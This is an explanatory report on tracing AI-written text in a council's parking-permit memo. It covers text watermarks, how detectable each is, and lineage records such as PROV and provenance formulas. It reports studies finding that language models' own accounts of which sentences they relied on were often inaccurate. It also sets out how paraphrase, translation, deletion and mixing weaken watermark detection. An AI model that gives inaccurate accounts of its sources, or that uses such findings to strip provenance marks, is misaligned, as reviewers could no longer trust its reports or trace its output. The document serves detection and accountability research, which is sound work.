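In the parking case, tool A's words are rewritten twice, first by the caseworker and then by tool B. In *Stability-Aware Feature Design for Robust Watermark Detection in Machine-Generated Text*, Mansouri, Marvania and Safikhani (2026) tested text with a green-list watermark through up to eight rounds of paraphrase. They cut passages written by Llama 3 to 1,500 tokens and had a Mistral model paraphrase each one, with each later round rewriting the previous paraphrase. At a false positive rate of 1%, the ordinary z-score test detected 42% of the passages after one round and 24% after eight.

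An unedited passage of that length would almost always pass the watermark test, so the first rewrite weakened the watermark more than the next seven combined. The words that survive one paraphrase are probably ones that any paraphraser tends to keep, such as names and fixed terms. The meaning had also drifted by the eighth round, with a measure of similarity to the original falling from 0.92 after one round to 0.68.

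Paraphrasing may also leave one paragraph nearly intact and rewrite the next, and a score for the whole text averages the two. Mansouri and colleagues therefore moved a 50-token window along the text in steps of ten and computed a z-score in each window. They recorded 20 features of the results, including the highest score, how much neighbouring windows resembled each other, and the length of unbroken runs of green tokens. A classifier trained on these features detected 65% of the passages after one paraphrase and 43% after eight.

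Detection improved more when the detector itself paraphrased the text again. A watermarked passage should keep a fairly steady score in each window, while the scores of human text should vary at random. Adding this measure raised detection to 84% after one round and 64% after eight. Each extra paraphrase takes 15 to 30 seconds on a specialised chip, which would be acceptable for a disputed case but slow for screening every memo.

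The gains are large, but the strict threshold, a 1% false positive rate, depended on roughly three texts because each test set contained only about 300 human texts. Performance also fell substantially at 300 tokens, which is closer to the length of tool A's summary. Even a successful detection applies only to the document as a whole, so locating the marked passages requires other methods.

### Watermarks carried by meaning

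A watermark might last longer in a text's meaning than in its words if rewriting changes the words but keeps the meaning. Schemes that watermark meaning rely on a sentence encoder, a model that turns a sentence into a list of numbers called a vector. Sentences with similar meanings get similar vectors. For example, "She can walk 100 metres" and "she manages about a hundred metres on foot" should have similar vectors even though they share few words.

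SemStamp, which Hou and colleagues introduced in 2023, applies the green list to sentences instead of words. The software computes a vector for the sentence just written, then uses that vector and the secret key to divide the space of possible meanings into green and red regions. The model then drafts candidates for the next sentence until one falls in a green region. To test a text, the detector recomputes the regions from each sentence and counts how often the next sentence is green.

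Because the facts are fixed, a meaning-based watermark has to rely on how the model divides and arranges them, which editors often change. If tool A must report the walking test, every accurate candidate will say roughly the same thing, but the software can choose among candidates that mention the date of the test first, join the test result to another finding or leave a detail for later.

SemStamp is fragile for this reason. When Li and colleagues had GPT-3.5 paraphrase 500 texts, most of the paraphrases had a different number of sentences from the originals. Suppose the caseworker splits "She completed the test on a good day and walked 100 metres" into two sentences. Neither half has the vector of the original, and the next sentence now has a different predecessor, so the detector checks it against the wrong regions. In tests by Huo and colleagues, SemStamp's watermark survived a plain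 rewrite by GPT-4.1-mini in 29% to 50% of passages, hardly better than SynthID-Text, and survived translation into Chinese and back in 55% to 64%.

AliMark removes the dependence on the previous sentence. Its key fixes a long sequence of bits, eight for each sentence the model will write, and eight secret directions in the space of vectors. Each direction divides the space in two, and the side on which a sentence's vector falls gives one bit. The model drafts 64 candidates for each sentence, and the software chooses one whose eight bits best match the next eight in the sequence.

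The detector reads the bits of the finished text and calculates how much would need to be inserted, deleted or changed to turn them into the secret sequence. A missing sentence leaves one gap, but the sentences around it can still be matched. To allow for splits and merges, the detector also tries every version of the text with two neighbouring sentences joined or one sentence cut in the middle, and keeps the best score. A 12-sentence text has 24 versions, including the original.

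Li and colleagues detected AliMark in 29% to 60% of texts rewritten by GPT-3.5, and SemStamp in 6% to 17%, at a false positive rate of 1%. But AliMark's detector undoes only one split or merge at a time, so a caseworker who restructures a whole paragraph can still unintentionally prevent detection.

Huo and colleagues designed SAMark to survive changes in sentence order too. It uses two secret directions and, for each response, randomly picks a side of each, for example the positive side of the first and the negative side of the second. Every sentence has to follow that pattern, so the order of the sentences no longer matters. The detector infers the pattern from the majority of sentences and tests whether the sentences agree more strongly than those in unmarked text.

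A small change in meaning can move a sentence across a nearby dividing line, so SAMark favours candidates far from the line. In one test, this raised detection after the heavier rewrite from 67% to 93%. Across both models and both kinds of text, SAMark's watermark survived in 78% to 93% of passages after the plain rewrite and in 82% to 88% after translation into Chinese and back.

SemField is simpler still. The key gives a single direction, and the software picks whichever of 64 candidate sentences most improves the alignment of the whole text with it. The detector adds up the sentence vectors to get A and computes

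z = (ω · A) / |A|

where ω is the secret direction and |A| is the length of A. Dividing by that length stops repeated sentences from counting as new evidence. Since a sum does not depend on the order of its terms, rearranging intact sentences leaves the score exactly the same.

Gumma and colleagues compared 14 watermarking methods on the same 500 news texts. After Qwen3.8-27B rewrote every text in full, the detection rates for one of the three generating models, at a false positive rate of 1%, were 71% for SemField, 60% for SAMark, 37% for AliMark, 11% for SynthID-Text and 9% for SemStamp. The ranking of the top methods is uncertain because each new method tends to do best in its inventors' own paper. The gap between the best meaning-based watermarks and SynthID-Text is more believable because three papers report it.

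These watermarks take a lot of computation to produce. Huo and colleagues found that SAMark generated about 47 tokens for every token it kept, and SemStamp about 65, while SynthID-Text generated one. A provider would have to generate the extra tokens for every response to make the minority that are edited easier to trace.

Watermarks like SemField's may also produce false positives in clusters, because the formula gives similar scores to texts with similar vectors. The false positive rate is correct on average over all possible keys, but a provider tests with only one. If a human-written memo about walking distance scores high under that key by chance, the council's other memos about walking distance probably will too. A rate measured on mixed news stories would not show this, so the council would need to test the detector on its own old memos first.

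### What summaries and translations remove

A summary removes some sentences and rewords others, and each removed sentence takes away part of the watermark. Deletions also weaken SemStamp in a second way, because it checks each sentence against the one before it, and a deletion gives the next sentence a new predecessor. Li and colleagues found that deleting a fifth of the sentences at random cut SemStamp's detection rate to about 50%, even at a lenient false positive rate of 5%.

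SemField survived deletion much better. After removing 80% of the sentences, Gumma and colleagues still detected it in 72% to 81% of texts, compared with 21% to 23% for SAMark. The remaining sentences all leaned towards the same secret direction, so their sum did too.

This deletion test resembles an extract more than a summary because it left the remaining sentences unchanged. Gumma and colleagues tested deletion and paraphrase separately. A caseworker who condenses tool A's twenty sentences to four does both at once and also combines facts from several sentences into one. A combined sentence might still lean towards SemField's direction, since the scheme works by adding vectors, but this is a guess because the experiment did not test it.

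A watermark of any design is little help with attribution if only one claim survives. Under SemField, the first sentence is the best of 64 candidates. An ordinary sentence from the same model would beat it about once in 65 attempts, so it would not normally pass a 1% threshold alone. A meaning-based watermark would be no better than a word-based one for attributing tool A's claim about 100 metres once someone had taken it out of the summary.

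Gumma and colleagues also tested marked text pasted into a longer document, mixing it with unrelated human sentences until 80% of the result was unmarked. Tool A's summary is in roughly the same situation in the memo. They detected SemField in 37% to 53% of the mixtures and SAMark in 0.2%.

The translation results also don't show how well watermarks survive one-way translation, because every test translated the text back into English. After a one-way translation, a word-based detector has almost none of the original tokens to check. A meaning-based detector would need an encoder that gives an English sentence and its Polish translation nearly the same vector, and translating text into Chinese and back does not test that.

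### When the mark outlives the meaning

A watermark that survives editing can also lead people to blame the wrong party for an error. Suppose tool A correctly wrote that the applicant "cannot walk 100 metres without stopping", and the caseworker accidentally changed "cannot" to "can". With a green list and a one-token window, the change affects two tokens out of 400, so the expected score falls only from 10 to about 9.95. The detector would still find tool A's watermark with very high confidence, and the council might blame the tool for the caseworker's mistake.

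*Tracing Provenance and Detecting Tampering with Complementary LLM Watermarks* describes a dilemma for any scheme with a single signal, because a signal that survives edits cannot also reveal them. In the paper's test, a language model reversed the sentiment of watermarked texts while changing only a limited share of the words. When 1% of intact texts were wrongly flagged as altered, a lower watermark score identified at most 23% of the reversals for the green-list watermark and at most 13% for SynthID-Text.

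A watermark tied to meaning can still fail to detect a reversed meaning. In the same experiment, SIR, which chooses its preferred words according to the meaning of the preceding text, detected none of the reversals in two of the four settings. Encoders give similar vectors to sentences about the same subject, even when their meanings are opposite, as in "she can walk 100 metres" and "she cannot walk 100 metres".

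The paper's solution, Cocktail, puts two watermarks into every word choice. Both use SynthID-Text's tournament, with separate keys and rounds. The durable mark hashes one preceding token, so an edit disturbs it only locally. The fragile mark hashes all the preceding text, so changing one word gives the detector the wrong bits for everything after it. Before hashing, the software removes differences in capitals, spacing and invisible characters, which might otherwise break the fragile mark when someone merely copies the text.

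The detector checks the durable mark first. If it is missing, the text counts as unmarked. If the durable and fragile marks are both present, the text counts as intact, and if only the durable one is present, it counts as tampered. With four durable rounds for each fragile one, Cocktail caught 96% to 98% of the sentiment reversals and detected 83% to 92% of texts after DIPPER paraphrased them. An equal split caught slightly more reversals but detected only 79% to 82% of the paraphrased texts.

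The label "tampered" would mislead an office, because correcting a spelling breaks the fragile watermark just as reversing a finding does. Once the caseworker had rewritten the summary, the detector would give every honest memo the same label as a falsified one. Even an exact copy would fail if the detector read it as part of the memo, because different text would come before it. The council would have to test the pasted passage separately, starting from its first word.

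The pair of marks would be most useful when someone claims to be quoting tool A exactly. If the summary still carried both, the council would have good evidence that most of the wording came from the tool. But an edit near the end of the text disturbs only the few tokens that follow it, so if tool A closed with a recommendation to grant the permit and someone changed "grant" to "refuse", the summary could still pass as intact.

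## Finding the AI-written share and passages in merged text

The caseworker's rewrite of tool A's summary scored z = 3 on average, below the threshold of 4. Pasting it into the 2,000-token memo makes the watermark harder to find. The rewrite still contributes 30 surplus green tokens, but the other 1,600 tokens add chance variation, which raises the standard deviation of the count from 10 to about 22. The memo's expected score is therefore about 1.3, and one in eleven entirely human memos would score at least that high.

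An auditor who knew where the summary began and ended could score those 400 tokens alone and get back to 3. But the score drops when the window doesn't match the summary. A 200-token window inside the summary averages 2.1, as does an 800-token window that contains all of it. A 400-token window that overlaps only half the summary averages 1.5.

The auditor does not know where any AI-written passage is, so she has to test many windows, and each extra window raises the chance that human text scores high by luck. Suppose she moves a 400-token window along the memo in steps of 50, which gives 33 windows. A single window of human text scores above 3 about 0.13% of the time, but the chance that at least one of the 33 does could be as high as 4.5%. To bring the rate for the whole search back to 0.13%, she would have to raise the threshold to about 3.9, and only about one rewrite in six would pass.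 Trying several window lengths would push the threshold higher still.

### Estimating the marked share

The auditor could instead ask how much of the text is marked. The marked share is the fraction of a document's tokens that came from a watermarked model. As noted earlier, a green-list score mixes this share with the strength of the marking:

observed green rate − 0.5 = marked share × (green rate of marked tokens − 0.5)

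In the rewritten summary, 230 of 400 tokens (57.5%) are green. That fits an AI-written share of 30% if marked tokens are green 75% of the time, as the example assumes. It fits a share of 60% equally well if the marking was half as strong, so that marked tokens are green 62.5% of the time. With a longer text, the auditor could measure the surplus of green tokens more precisely, but still couldn't tell whether it came from a small share of strongly marked text or a larger share of weakly marked text.

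Li, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal Estimation of Watermark Proportions in Hybrid AI-Human Texts*, prove that the share is not identifiable under a green list, meaning that different shares can produce exactly the same data. They also analyzed the estimate given by maximum likelihood, which picks the values that make the observed data most probable, after adding a tiny penalty on large values to break ties. Their formula gives the summary a share of 37% whether the true share is 30% or 60%, because the penalty determines which of the equally likely values is chosen. A provider could estimate the share better if it knew how often its own marked tokens were green in similar text, but that rate varies with how much freedom the text allows in word choice.

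Some watermarks that score each token on a continuous scale, instead of yes or no, don't have this problem. One of them is Gumbel-max, which OpenAI once implemented internally. At each step, the key gives every candidate token a random-looking number between 0 and 1. The software raises each number to the power 1/p, where p is the model's probability for that token, and picks the token with the highest result. This favors likely tokens, but among equally likely ones it picks the one with the highest number. The detector looks up the numbers for the tokens in the finished text. In human text they are spread evenly between 0 and 1, while in marked text low numbers are scarce.

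The share can be estimated from the shortage of low numbers. Suppose 30% of a text is marked and every marked word was a choice between two equally likely candidates. About 10% of the numbers in human text fall below 0.1, but only 1% of those in marked text do, because both candidates would need a number that low. The mixture has 7.3% below 0.1, which is 27% fewer than in human text, so the first estimate of the share is 27%. A cutoff of 0.01 gives 29.7%. As the cutoff falls, marked words contribute almost nothing below it, so their unknown probabilities hardly affect the estimate, but few tokens are left to count. In a 400-token text, only about three numbers would fall below 0.01, and one more or one fewer would move the estimate by 25 percentage points.

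Li and colleagues therefore improved the estimate with reference texts from a similar model that had the watermark on throughout. These texts show how often fully marked text produces low numbers, so the auditor can use a higher cutoff and correct for the marked words below it. Their best estimator drops the cutoff and weights every number by how well it separates marked from unmarked text. In a simulation with a million token scores, its average error was 0.11 percentage points, compared with 2.1 for the simple count. On web text from three open models, the error was 0.4 to 0.5 points at a temperature of 1.0, but 2.6 to 7.5 points at 0.7, where the models' output was less random. Labelling each token as marked or unmarked and counting the labels did much worse, with errors of 8 to 28 points across the Gumbel-max tests.

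The council's memo has only 2,000 scores, so the estimate would have a standard deviation of about four percentage points even with perfect reference data and two equally likely candidates for every marked word. Because 120 of the memo's tokens still carry signal, the true figure is 6%, which the auditor could hardly tell from zero.

The reference texts matter because estimating the AI-written share without them can take much more text. Chai and Wang (2026) calculated how much in *Sample Complexities of Estimating Gumbel–Max Watermark Proportions*. Halving an error normally takes four times as much data. Under the guarantee for their estimator, it takes about six times as much if the highest probability the model ever gives a single word is 50%, and about 35 times as much if it is 90%. They also proved that every method using the same scores has this kind of slowdown in the worst case. Factual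 writing is close to that case because many of its words are nearly certain.

An estimator that also used the numbers of the candidate words that did not appear would restore the usual fourfold rule. But the bound on the amount of text would then include a factor that grows exponentially with vocabulary size, so the bound is little help for models with tens of thousands of tokens. Chai and Wang note that purely marked reference texts are rarely available. Tool A's provider could generate as many as it liked, so it is much better placed than the council to estimate the share.

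Even an accurate estimate would understate the share of words that tool A wrote, because Li and colleagues count a token as marked only if its signal survives, and the signal fades faster than the words do. Their model also assumes that edits are spread fairly evenly, which is wrong if, for example, people revise the start of each paragraph more heavily.

Li and colleagues suggest that an institution might cap AI text at 10% in critical documents such as legal briefs, but they acknowledge that the share of AI text does not measure how important that text is. The refusal depends on four words, "Can walk 100 metres", in a memo of about 1,500.

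### The share of texts in a collection

An auditor with hundreds of cases may want to know how many documents contain any AI text. This is the prevalence of marked texts, which is different from the marked share of any one text. If 6% of all the tokens in 100 memos are marked, tool A may have written 6% of every memo or all of six memos.

Han and Hashimoto (2026), in *Reconciling Privacy with Provenance for Language Model Watermarks*, designed a watermark for estimating how common AI-written text is while revealing little about any single text. They were responding to complaints that watermarks such as Claude's amount to surveillance. Their method borrows from surveys on sensitive subjects, where respondents answer partly at random. No single answer exposes anyone, but the researcher can correct the average because the amount of randomness is known.

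The watermark uses a key to colour each complete response green or red, with equal chances. If the model drafts a green response, the software returns it. If the draft is red, the software returns it with a probability of 37% and otherwise asks for another draft. About 73% of the marked responses end up green, compared with 50% of other texts, so one green text is only weak evidence. In a large collection the difference adds up:

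prevalence = (share of green texts − 0.5) / (0.73 − 0.5)

If 1,116 of 2,000 texts are green, the estimate is about 25%. In tests on collections of that size, Han and Hashimoto's estimates were off by less than half a percentage point on average, and nine out of ten fell within about seven points of the average estimate. With only 100 essays on one topic, the typical error was about 11 points, even though they relaxed the privacy setting.

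The colour depends on the exact sequence of tokens. If the caseworker changes one word in the part that the software hashes, the text gets a new colour at random and looks like any unmarked text. In the council's files, this method would count unedited copies of AI summaries but miss the rewritten ones. Han and Hashimoto leave the problem of making the method robust to small edits for future work.

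An auditor could apply the same correction to an ordinary detector's results by subtracting its false positive rate from the share of texts it flagged, then dividing by its detection rate minus its false positive rate. The weak point is the detection rate, which ranged from 24% to 44% for SynthID-Text after a plain rewrite in tests by Huo and colleagues. If a detector with a 1% false positive rate flagged 100 of 1,000 rewritten summaries, the AI-written share could be anywhere from 21% to 39%, depending on where in that range its detection rate fell.

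### Locating marked passages

A reviewer may find the position of the AI text more useful than its share, because she can compare a highlighted passage with the medical file. *TextSeal* (Sander, Chang and colleagues, 2026) describes a Meta watermark based on Gumbel-max, with a detector that searches for watermarked passages. The detector uses windows of 50, 100, 200 tokens and so on, and moves each along the text in steps of half its length. This gives about 160 windows for the council's memo, far fewer than the possible pairs of start and end points.

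The detector then corrects for having searched many windows. Each window has a p-value, the probability that unmarked text would score at least as high. The detector multiplies the best window's p-value by the number of windows, then by three because it also tries a whole-document test and a combination of several windows. The search still works well for pasted text. If tool A's original summary sits in the memo unchanged with a z of 10, its p-value is about 1 in 10²³, and multiplying by 480 makes no practical difference. The search works badly for text that has already lost most of its signal. The caseworker's version, with a z of 3, has a p-value of 0.00135, which the correction raises to 0.65, so it provides no evidence.

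Sander and colleagues tested the search by inserting a 400-token AI answer into Wikipedia text. The whole-document test stopped reaching a p-value of 0.01 once the document exceeded about 4,000 tokens, but the search still gave a p-value below 0.0001 at 12,000 tokens, when only 3.3% of the text was marked.

Splitting the answer made it harder to find. In an 8,000-token document, the search succeeded with up to three fragments but not with five of about 80 tokens each. One reason is that the correction has to allow for every possible combination of windows, and even in the council's shorter memo there are about 820 million ways to choose five windows out of 160. A caseworker who spreads tool A's sentences across several sections of the memo would unintentionally cause the same problem.

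The highlighted passages are also less certain than the overall result, because once a document passes the corrected test, TextSeal uses a more lenient local threshold to draw their boundaries. The false positive rate therefore applies only to the claim that the memo contains marked text somewhere, not to each highlighted sentence, and the highlighting could include some of the therapist's findings.

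### Giving each AI agent its own key

TextSeal checks for one provider's mark. *When Only the Final Text Survives* (Nian, Cao and colleagues, 2026) covers the case where several AI agents have written a text together and an auditor wants to know which agent wrote which part. In its method, Implicit Execution Tracing, each agent has its own key and slightly shifts its word probabilities in a pattern set by that key. The auditor has a registry of all the keys.

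The auditor's software moves a 64-token window along the text in steps of 16, scores each window under every agent's key, and records the top agent's lead over the runner-up. The lead shrinks where one agent's text meets another's, because the window contains some of each. To avoid marking every small dip as a boundary, the software uses a form of change-point detection that adds up deviations from the average lead and places a boundary where the running total becomes large enough. It then attributes each segment to the agent whose key scores highest there.

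In text from teams of four to six agents, Nian and colleagues' method assigned 82% to 87% of tokens to the right agent. GPT-5-mini, given only the text and the number of agents, got at most 32% right. Green-list watermarks with a separate key for each agent reached 79% to 83%, so most of the accuracy came from having separate keys, and Nian and colleagues' watermark added a few points. Tripling the number of keys in the registry from four to twelve lowered accuracy by only 0.3 points.

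Nian and colleagues also used Who&When, a benchmark of transcripts in which teams of AI agents failed at a task. A small model, Llama 3.1 8B, had to name the agent responsible, using three procedures. The researchers either removed the agents' names from the transcript or joined all the turns and cut the text again at random points.

| Transcript | Right agent named without tracing | Right agent named with tracing |
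|---|---|---|
| Intact | 35–54% | 33–54% |
| Names removed | 0–4% | 22–24% |
| Boundaries scrambled | 25–34% | 35–37% |

Tracing clearly helps when names are removed, although it recovers only about half of the original accuracy. The gains with scrambled boundaries are less certain. Under one procedure, the model did better with scrambled boundaries (37%) than with an intact transcript (33%), which suggests that differences of a few points are noise. The model also has to work out what went wrong, so these figures understate how well the tracing itself works. Finding the step that caused the failure was harder. Even with tracing, the model found it in at most 19% of cases when names were removed or boundaries were scrambled.

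Translating the text into French and back lowered token accuracy by 2.4%, and going through Chinese lowered it by 5.3%, but the software was given the segment boundaries for this test. Replacing a tenth of the segments with unmarked text lowered accuracy by 5.6%. Nian and colleagues did not test ordinary paraphrase, but they say that heavier rewriting gradually erodes the signal. The losses are smaller than those of SynthID-Text partly because choosing the most likely of four known agents takes less evidence than deciding whether a text is marked at all.

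That advantage becomes a weakness in the council's memo. The method assumes that the text consists of continuous segments, each by a registered agent. It has no category for human writing, so it would assign the therapist's report to whichever tool scored higher. A segment also has to be long enough to measure. Accuracy peaked with 64-token windows, about 48 words, whereas tool A's claim might be half a sentence inside a paragraph by the caseworker. Finally, every agent has to apply its key when it writes. A company could require this of agents it runs, but tools A and B come from different providers with no common registry.

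### When tool B rewrites the whole memo

Suppose that tool B rewrites every sentence of the memo instead of correcting a few words. A search for its mark would find one region covering the whole memo. The therapist's findings, the caseworker's notes and tool A's claim about the walking test would all carry tool B's mark, and the estimate of tool B's marked share would be close to 100%.

*How Good is Post-Hoc Watermarking With Language Model Rephrasing?* includes a clear example of watermarked text whose ideas came from someone other than the model. Researchers at Meta had a Llama model rewrite the scene from *A Christmas Carol* in which Scrooge tells the Ghost that he may be "an undigested bit of beef". The model kept the whole exchange and changed that phrase to "an undigested morsel of meat". Unmarked text would score as high as the rewrite on the watermark test only about once in 60,000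 attempts, although every idea in the scene is Dickens's.

A faithful rewrite leaves a weaker mark than the green-list example suggests, because the model has to keep the meaning. The same researchers had Llama 3.1 8B rewrite English Wikipedia paragraphs and examined results of 400 to 600 tokens. The median p-value was 0.015 at a temperature of 0.8 and 0.00015 at 1.0. If the strength of the evidence grew with length in the usual way, a 2,000-token memo rewritten at a temperature of 1.0 would have a z of about 7, well below the 22 calculated earlier for tool B but still far above the threshold.

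Rewriting a long text in one go can also remove content. When a smaller Llama model rewrote 2,500-token excerpts from Dickens, its versions were on average 22% shorter. When it worked in 500-token chunks, the loss fell to 2%. The test used only five excerpts, but it is a reason to check a polished memo for missing findings as well as new ones.

Tool B's rewrite also replaces many of the words that still carried tool A's mark. If this halves the remaining signal, tool A's expected score falls from 3 to 1.5 for the summary alone, and from 1.3 to less than 0.7 for the whole memo.

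Luo, Lin and colleagues (2024) found in *Lost in Overlap* that when a watermarked model paraphrases text carrying a different watermark, the two marks generally compete, so that as one becomes easier to detect, the other becomes harder. When both were weak green-list watermarks with different keys, detectors found the original mark in 53% of texts and the paraphraser's in only 20%, at a false positive rate of 1%. When the paraphrasing model added no watermark, the original was detectable in 72% of texts. The clearest watermark in a text may therefore not come from the last tool that edited it.

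A green list causes this competition because it makes tool B favour its own green words, and so more likely to replace some of tool A's words. Luo and colleagues did not test SynthID-Text, which in its standard setting leaves the model's average probabilities unchanged. On average, it should therefore damage an earlier watermark no more than an unwatermarked rewrite would.

### Why two detectors do not give one answer

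The council could ask both providers to test the final memo, but several different histories could produce any pair of yes-or-no results.

| Tool A's mark | Tool B's mark | Histories that fit |
|---|---|---|
| Not found | Found | People wrote the memo and tool B polished it; tool B rewrote tool A's summary; or tool B wrote everything |
| Found | Not found | Someone pasted tool A's text and tool B corrected only a few words; or nobody used tool B |
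| Found | Found | Tool B lightly rewrote tool A's text; or someone pasted tool A's text into a memo by tool B |
| Not found | Not found | People wrote the memo; editing removed both marks; or the tools did not mark their text |

The parking memo would probably produce the first row, which fits histories both with and without tool A.

Numerical shares would not settle the matter. Tool A's provider might estimate 3% and tool B's 100%, which add up to more than the whole memo because one word can match both keys. The council also could not find the human share by subtracting these figures from 100%. The therapist's findings would count as tool B's text, and any claim from tool A that the caseworker had fully reworded before the polish would not count towards tool A.

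Scores for each passage under both keys would be more useful, whether the providers exchanged them voluntarily or under EU rules on shared detection. The council could then see, for example, that traces of tool A's mark were concentrated in the paragraph about walking. But the scores would not show which tool had worked on that paragraph first, or whether the therapist had already written the same thing in her report. If the council had kept the memo from before the polish, tool A's provider could test that version instead, and a reviewer could see exactly which words tool B had changed.

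## Lineage records and what they lose at a merge

Testing the parking memo for two watermarks could not show which tool worked on a paragraph first, or whether the therapist had already made the same point. A lineage record can answer such questions because people or software create it during the work, and later rewording does not affect it. But a typical record lists only each step's inputs and outputs, so when a step combines several sources, it does not show which of them produced a given sentence.

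### The parking memo as a graph

The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets standards for the web, publishes PROV, a general vocabulary for lineage records. Its *PROV-DM* (2013) describes the history of a document as a graph of entities, activities and agents. An entity is a thing with some fixed aspects, such as a file or an idea. An activity takes place over time and uses or generates entities. An agent is a person, an organisation or a piece of software that bears some responsibility for what happened. For the parking case, the graph would contain five activities.

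| Activity | Agent | Entities used | Entity generated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summarising | Tool A | Medical file, including the walking test and the consultant's letter | Summary |
| Rewriting | Caseworker | Summary | Rewritten summary |
| Merging | Caseworker | Rewritten summary, therapist's report, caseworker's notes | Draft memo |
| Polishing | Tool B | Draft memo | Final memo |
| Deciding | Manager | Final memo | Refusal |

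The draft and the final memo are separate entities because their fixed aspects differ. PROV-DM gives the example of a car driven from Boston to Cambridge, which can be one entity before the journey and another after it. The council therefore has to save each version, because if people kept overwriting a single file, the graph would have no earlier versions to point to.

To trace the refusal, an auditor can start in the bottom row and find the activity that generated each entity used there. The consultant's letter appears only in the top row. Under PROV's definition of use, an entity cannot affect an activity that has not begun to use it. If the graph is complete, the manager decided without seeing the letter, which is close to the fault the ombudsman found in the Tower Hamlets case.

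PROV also has relations that link one entity directly to another. The general one is derivation, which means an earlier entity influenced a later one. A revision is a derivation that keeps substantial content from the original, as the final memo does from the draft. A quotation copies some or all of the original, as the caseworker would have done by pasting the summary unchanged. A primary source comes from someone with direct knowledge of the subject, such as the clinician who ran the walking test. PROV-DM has no relation specifically for paraphrase, so the council would have to record the rewritten summary as a revision or simply as a derivation.

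Use alone does not establish derivation. PROV-DM gives the example of a painter who mixes some paint but never applies it to the canvas. The painter used the paint, but the picture does not derive from it. Similarly, tool A used the consultant's letter in the file, but nothing from the letter reached the summary. Under PROV, whoever makes the record decides when a derivation exists. Software can log use automatically, but identifying a derivation often requires someone's judgment.

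### Following data through a decision

*Decision Provenance* (Singh, Cobbe and Norval, 2018) proposed using such records to hold organisations accountable for decisions made with the help of software. The proposal covers both the inputs to a decision and its consequences, across every organisation involved. Suppose an auditor discovers that tool A regularly leaves out letters that a certain hospital scans as images. Tracing forwards from tool A's summaries would produce a list of the memos and refusals that might need another look. Testing the wording of old refusal letters could not produce that list, because the omitted hospital letters would have left no trace in the wording.

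A graph with a node labelled "tool A" contains too little detail to explain an error. *PROV-AGENT* (Souza, Gueroudji et al., 2025) extends PROV to record the steps in an AI agent's work. The software records each tool run and each language model call as a separate activity, and links each model call to the prompt, the response and the model's details, including its name, provider and temperature. Those details would also help the council interpret a missing watermark.

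Souza and colleagues applied the system to a project at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, where an AI agent helps control a metal 3D printer. A physics model predicts the results of several possible settings for the next layer, and GPT-4o chooses among them. Each choice informs the next, so one bad decision could affect many layers. An engineer can use the graph to trace a faulty layer back to the prompt, sensor data and earlier decisions behind it.

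The preliminary evaluation showed that the graph could answer such queries, but did not measure how often engineers found the real cause of a fault. The live link between the sensors and the simulation was still under development. The software also captures only what someone has connected to it, for example by marking a function for recording, sending model calls through its wrapper, or linking a workflow tool or data store. If the council's supplier had connected tool A but not tool B, the graph would end at the draft memo.

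### Joint and alternative sources

The council cannot tell from a list of sources whether a result depends on all of them or would stand with only some. Database researchers can record the difference exactly using what Green, Karvounarakis and Tannen (2007), in *Provenance Semirings*, called how-provenance. Each source gets a letter, and each result gets a formula of those letters. Gatterbauer, in *Principles of scalable data management*, gives the basic rule that sources used jointly are multiplied and sources that serve as alternatives are added.

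Say the council's database lists an application as ready for decision once it has proof of address and at least one medical document. The parking application has proof of address (h), tool A's summary (a) and the therapist's report (t). Its place on the list has the formula

h·a + h·t

because the proof of address can combine with either medical document. To find out whether the application needed the AI summary to get on the list, the council sets a to zero. That leaves h·t, so the application would have been on the list anyway. Setting h to zero removes both terms, so the proof of address was essential.

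If the rule had required both medical documents, the formula would be h·a·t, and removing the AI summary would take the application off the list. The two rules produce the same list of sources (the proof of address, the summary and the report), so only the formula shows whether the AI summary was necessary or redundant.

Green and colleagues showed the same problem with two results of one database query. Both drew on rows r and s, but their formulas were 2r² + rs and 2s² + rs. The term 2r² means that there were two ways to obtain the result using row r twice. If r turns out to be wrong, the first result has no support left, while the second can still be obtained in two ways from s alone.

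The letters can also stand for degrees of confidence. In a lecture example, Suciu (2026) multiplies the confidence in sources used together and takes the highest product among the alternatives. If the council were certain of the address, 60% confident in the AI summary and 90% confident in the therapist's report, the entry on the list would have a confidence of 90%, or 54% under the stricter rule.

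### What an AI merge does to the formula

A database can write these formulas because it follows an explicit rule and carries out every step itself. If the caseworker gives tool B the proof of address, tool A's summary and the therapist's report and asks for a single memo, the log records that three documents went in and one came out, but it contains no formula for any sentence in the memo.

The sentence "The applicant can manage short journeys on foot" could have come about in several ways, each with a different consequence if tool A's claim about 100 metres proves wrong.

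| How tool B arrived at the sentence | Formula | Support left without tool A's summary |
|---|---|---|
| From the summary alone | a | None |
| From the report alone | t | All |
| From either, since each was sufficient | a + t | The report |
| By combining a point from each | a·t | Not enough |

Tool B may also have made the sentence up, in which case none of the three documents supports it. The log entry is the same for all five histories.

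Lin, Zeighami and Parameswaran (2026) argue in *Bolt-on, Verifiable Provenance for LLM-Powered Data Processing* that nobody can track sources through a language model the way a database does, because the model's computation is unknown, so the sources have to be worked out backwards from the answer. The obvious way is to ask the model which sentences it relied on. Lin and colleagues did this with five sets of 500 questions about documents, then asked each question again using only the sentences the model had listed. The answer stayed the same 65% of the time for GPT-4o mini, 74% for GPT-4o and 53% for Gemini 2 Flash. These are old models and current ones may do better, but a model's account of its own sources needs checking.

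Lin and colleagues' own method, BLIP, checks by repeated trials. It searches for a small part of the document that still makes the model give the same answer, discarding whole blocks of text first and then single sentences. It stops when removing any remaining sentence would change the answer. Testing sentences one by one from the start took more than two hours for documents averaging 9,000 tokens and cost over 100 times as much as asking the original question. BLIP's shortcuts reduce the cost to about the same as that question.

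For the question "How far can the applicant walk?", BLIP might return only the walking test. A reviewer would see that the claim rested on a single result from a good day. But BLIP would not return the consultant's letter, because the answer stays the same without it. The method finds enough text to reproduce an answer, which can be much less than the model should have considered. Lin and colleagues give an extreme case, in which a model is asked for the average of the numbers from 1 to 5. The number 3 alone reproduces the answer but does not explain well where the average came from.

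Without such a search, the council could cautiously mark every output as AI-derived if any of its inputs were. This rule misses no AI contribution as long as the log lists every input, but the mark spreads quickly. Suppose a tenth of the council's documents carry it and each new document draws on three existing ones, picked at random. The chance that all three are unmarked is 0.9³, or 73%, so 27% of the new documents get the mark. If the next set draws on those in the same way, 61% get it, and in the set after that 94% do. An oversight trigger based on the mark would soon apply to almost every case and could no longer direct reviewers to the ones that need attention.

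The mark spreads because the rule treats every use as a derivation, even when nothing from the input ends up in the output. Ruling out derivation is much safer. PROV-DM notes that a derivation requires a chain of use and generation, so a document with no chain leading back to an AI tool cannot derive from one. A complete record can therefore rule out an AI contribution even where it cannot show what an AI tool contributed.

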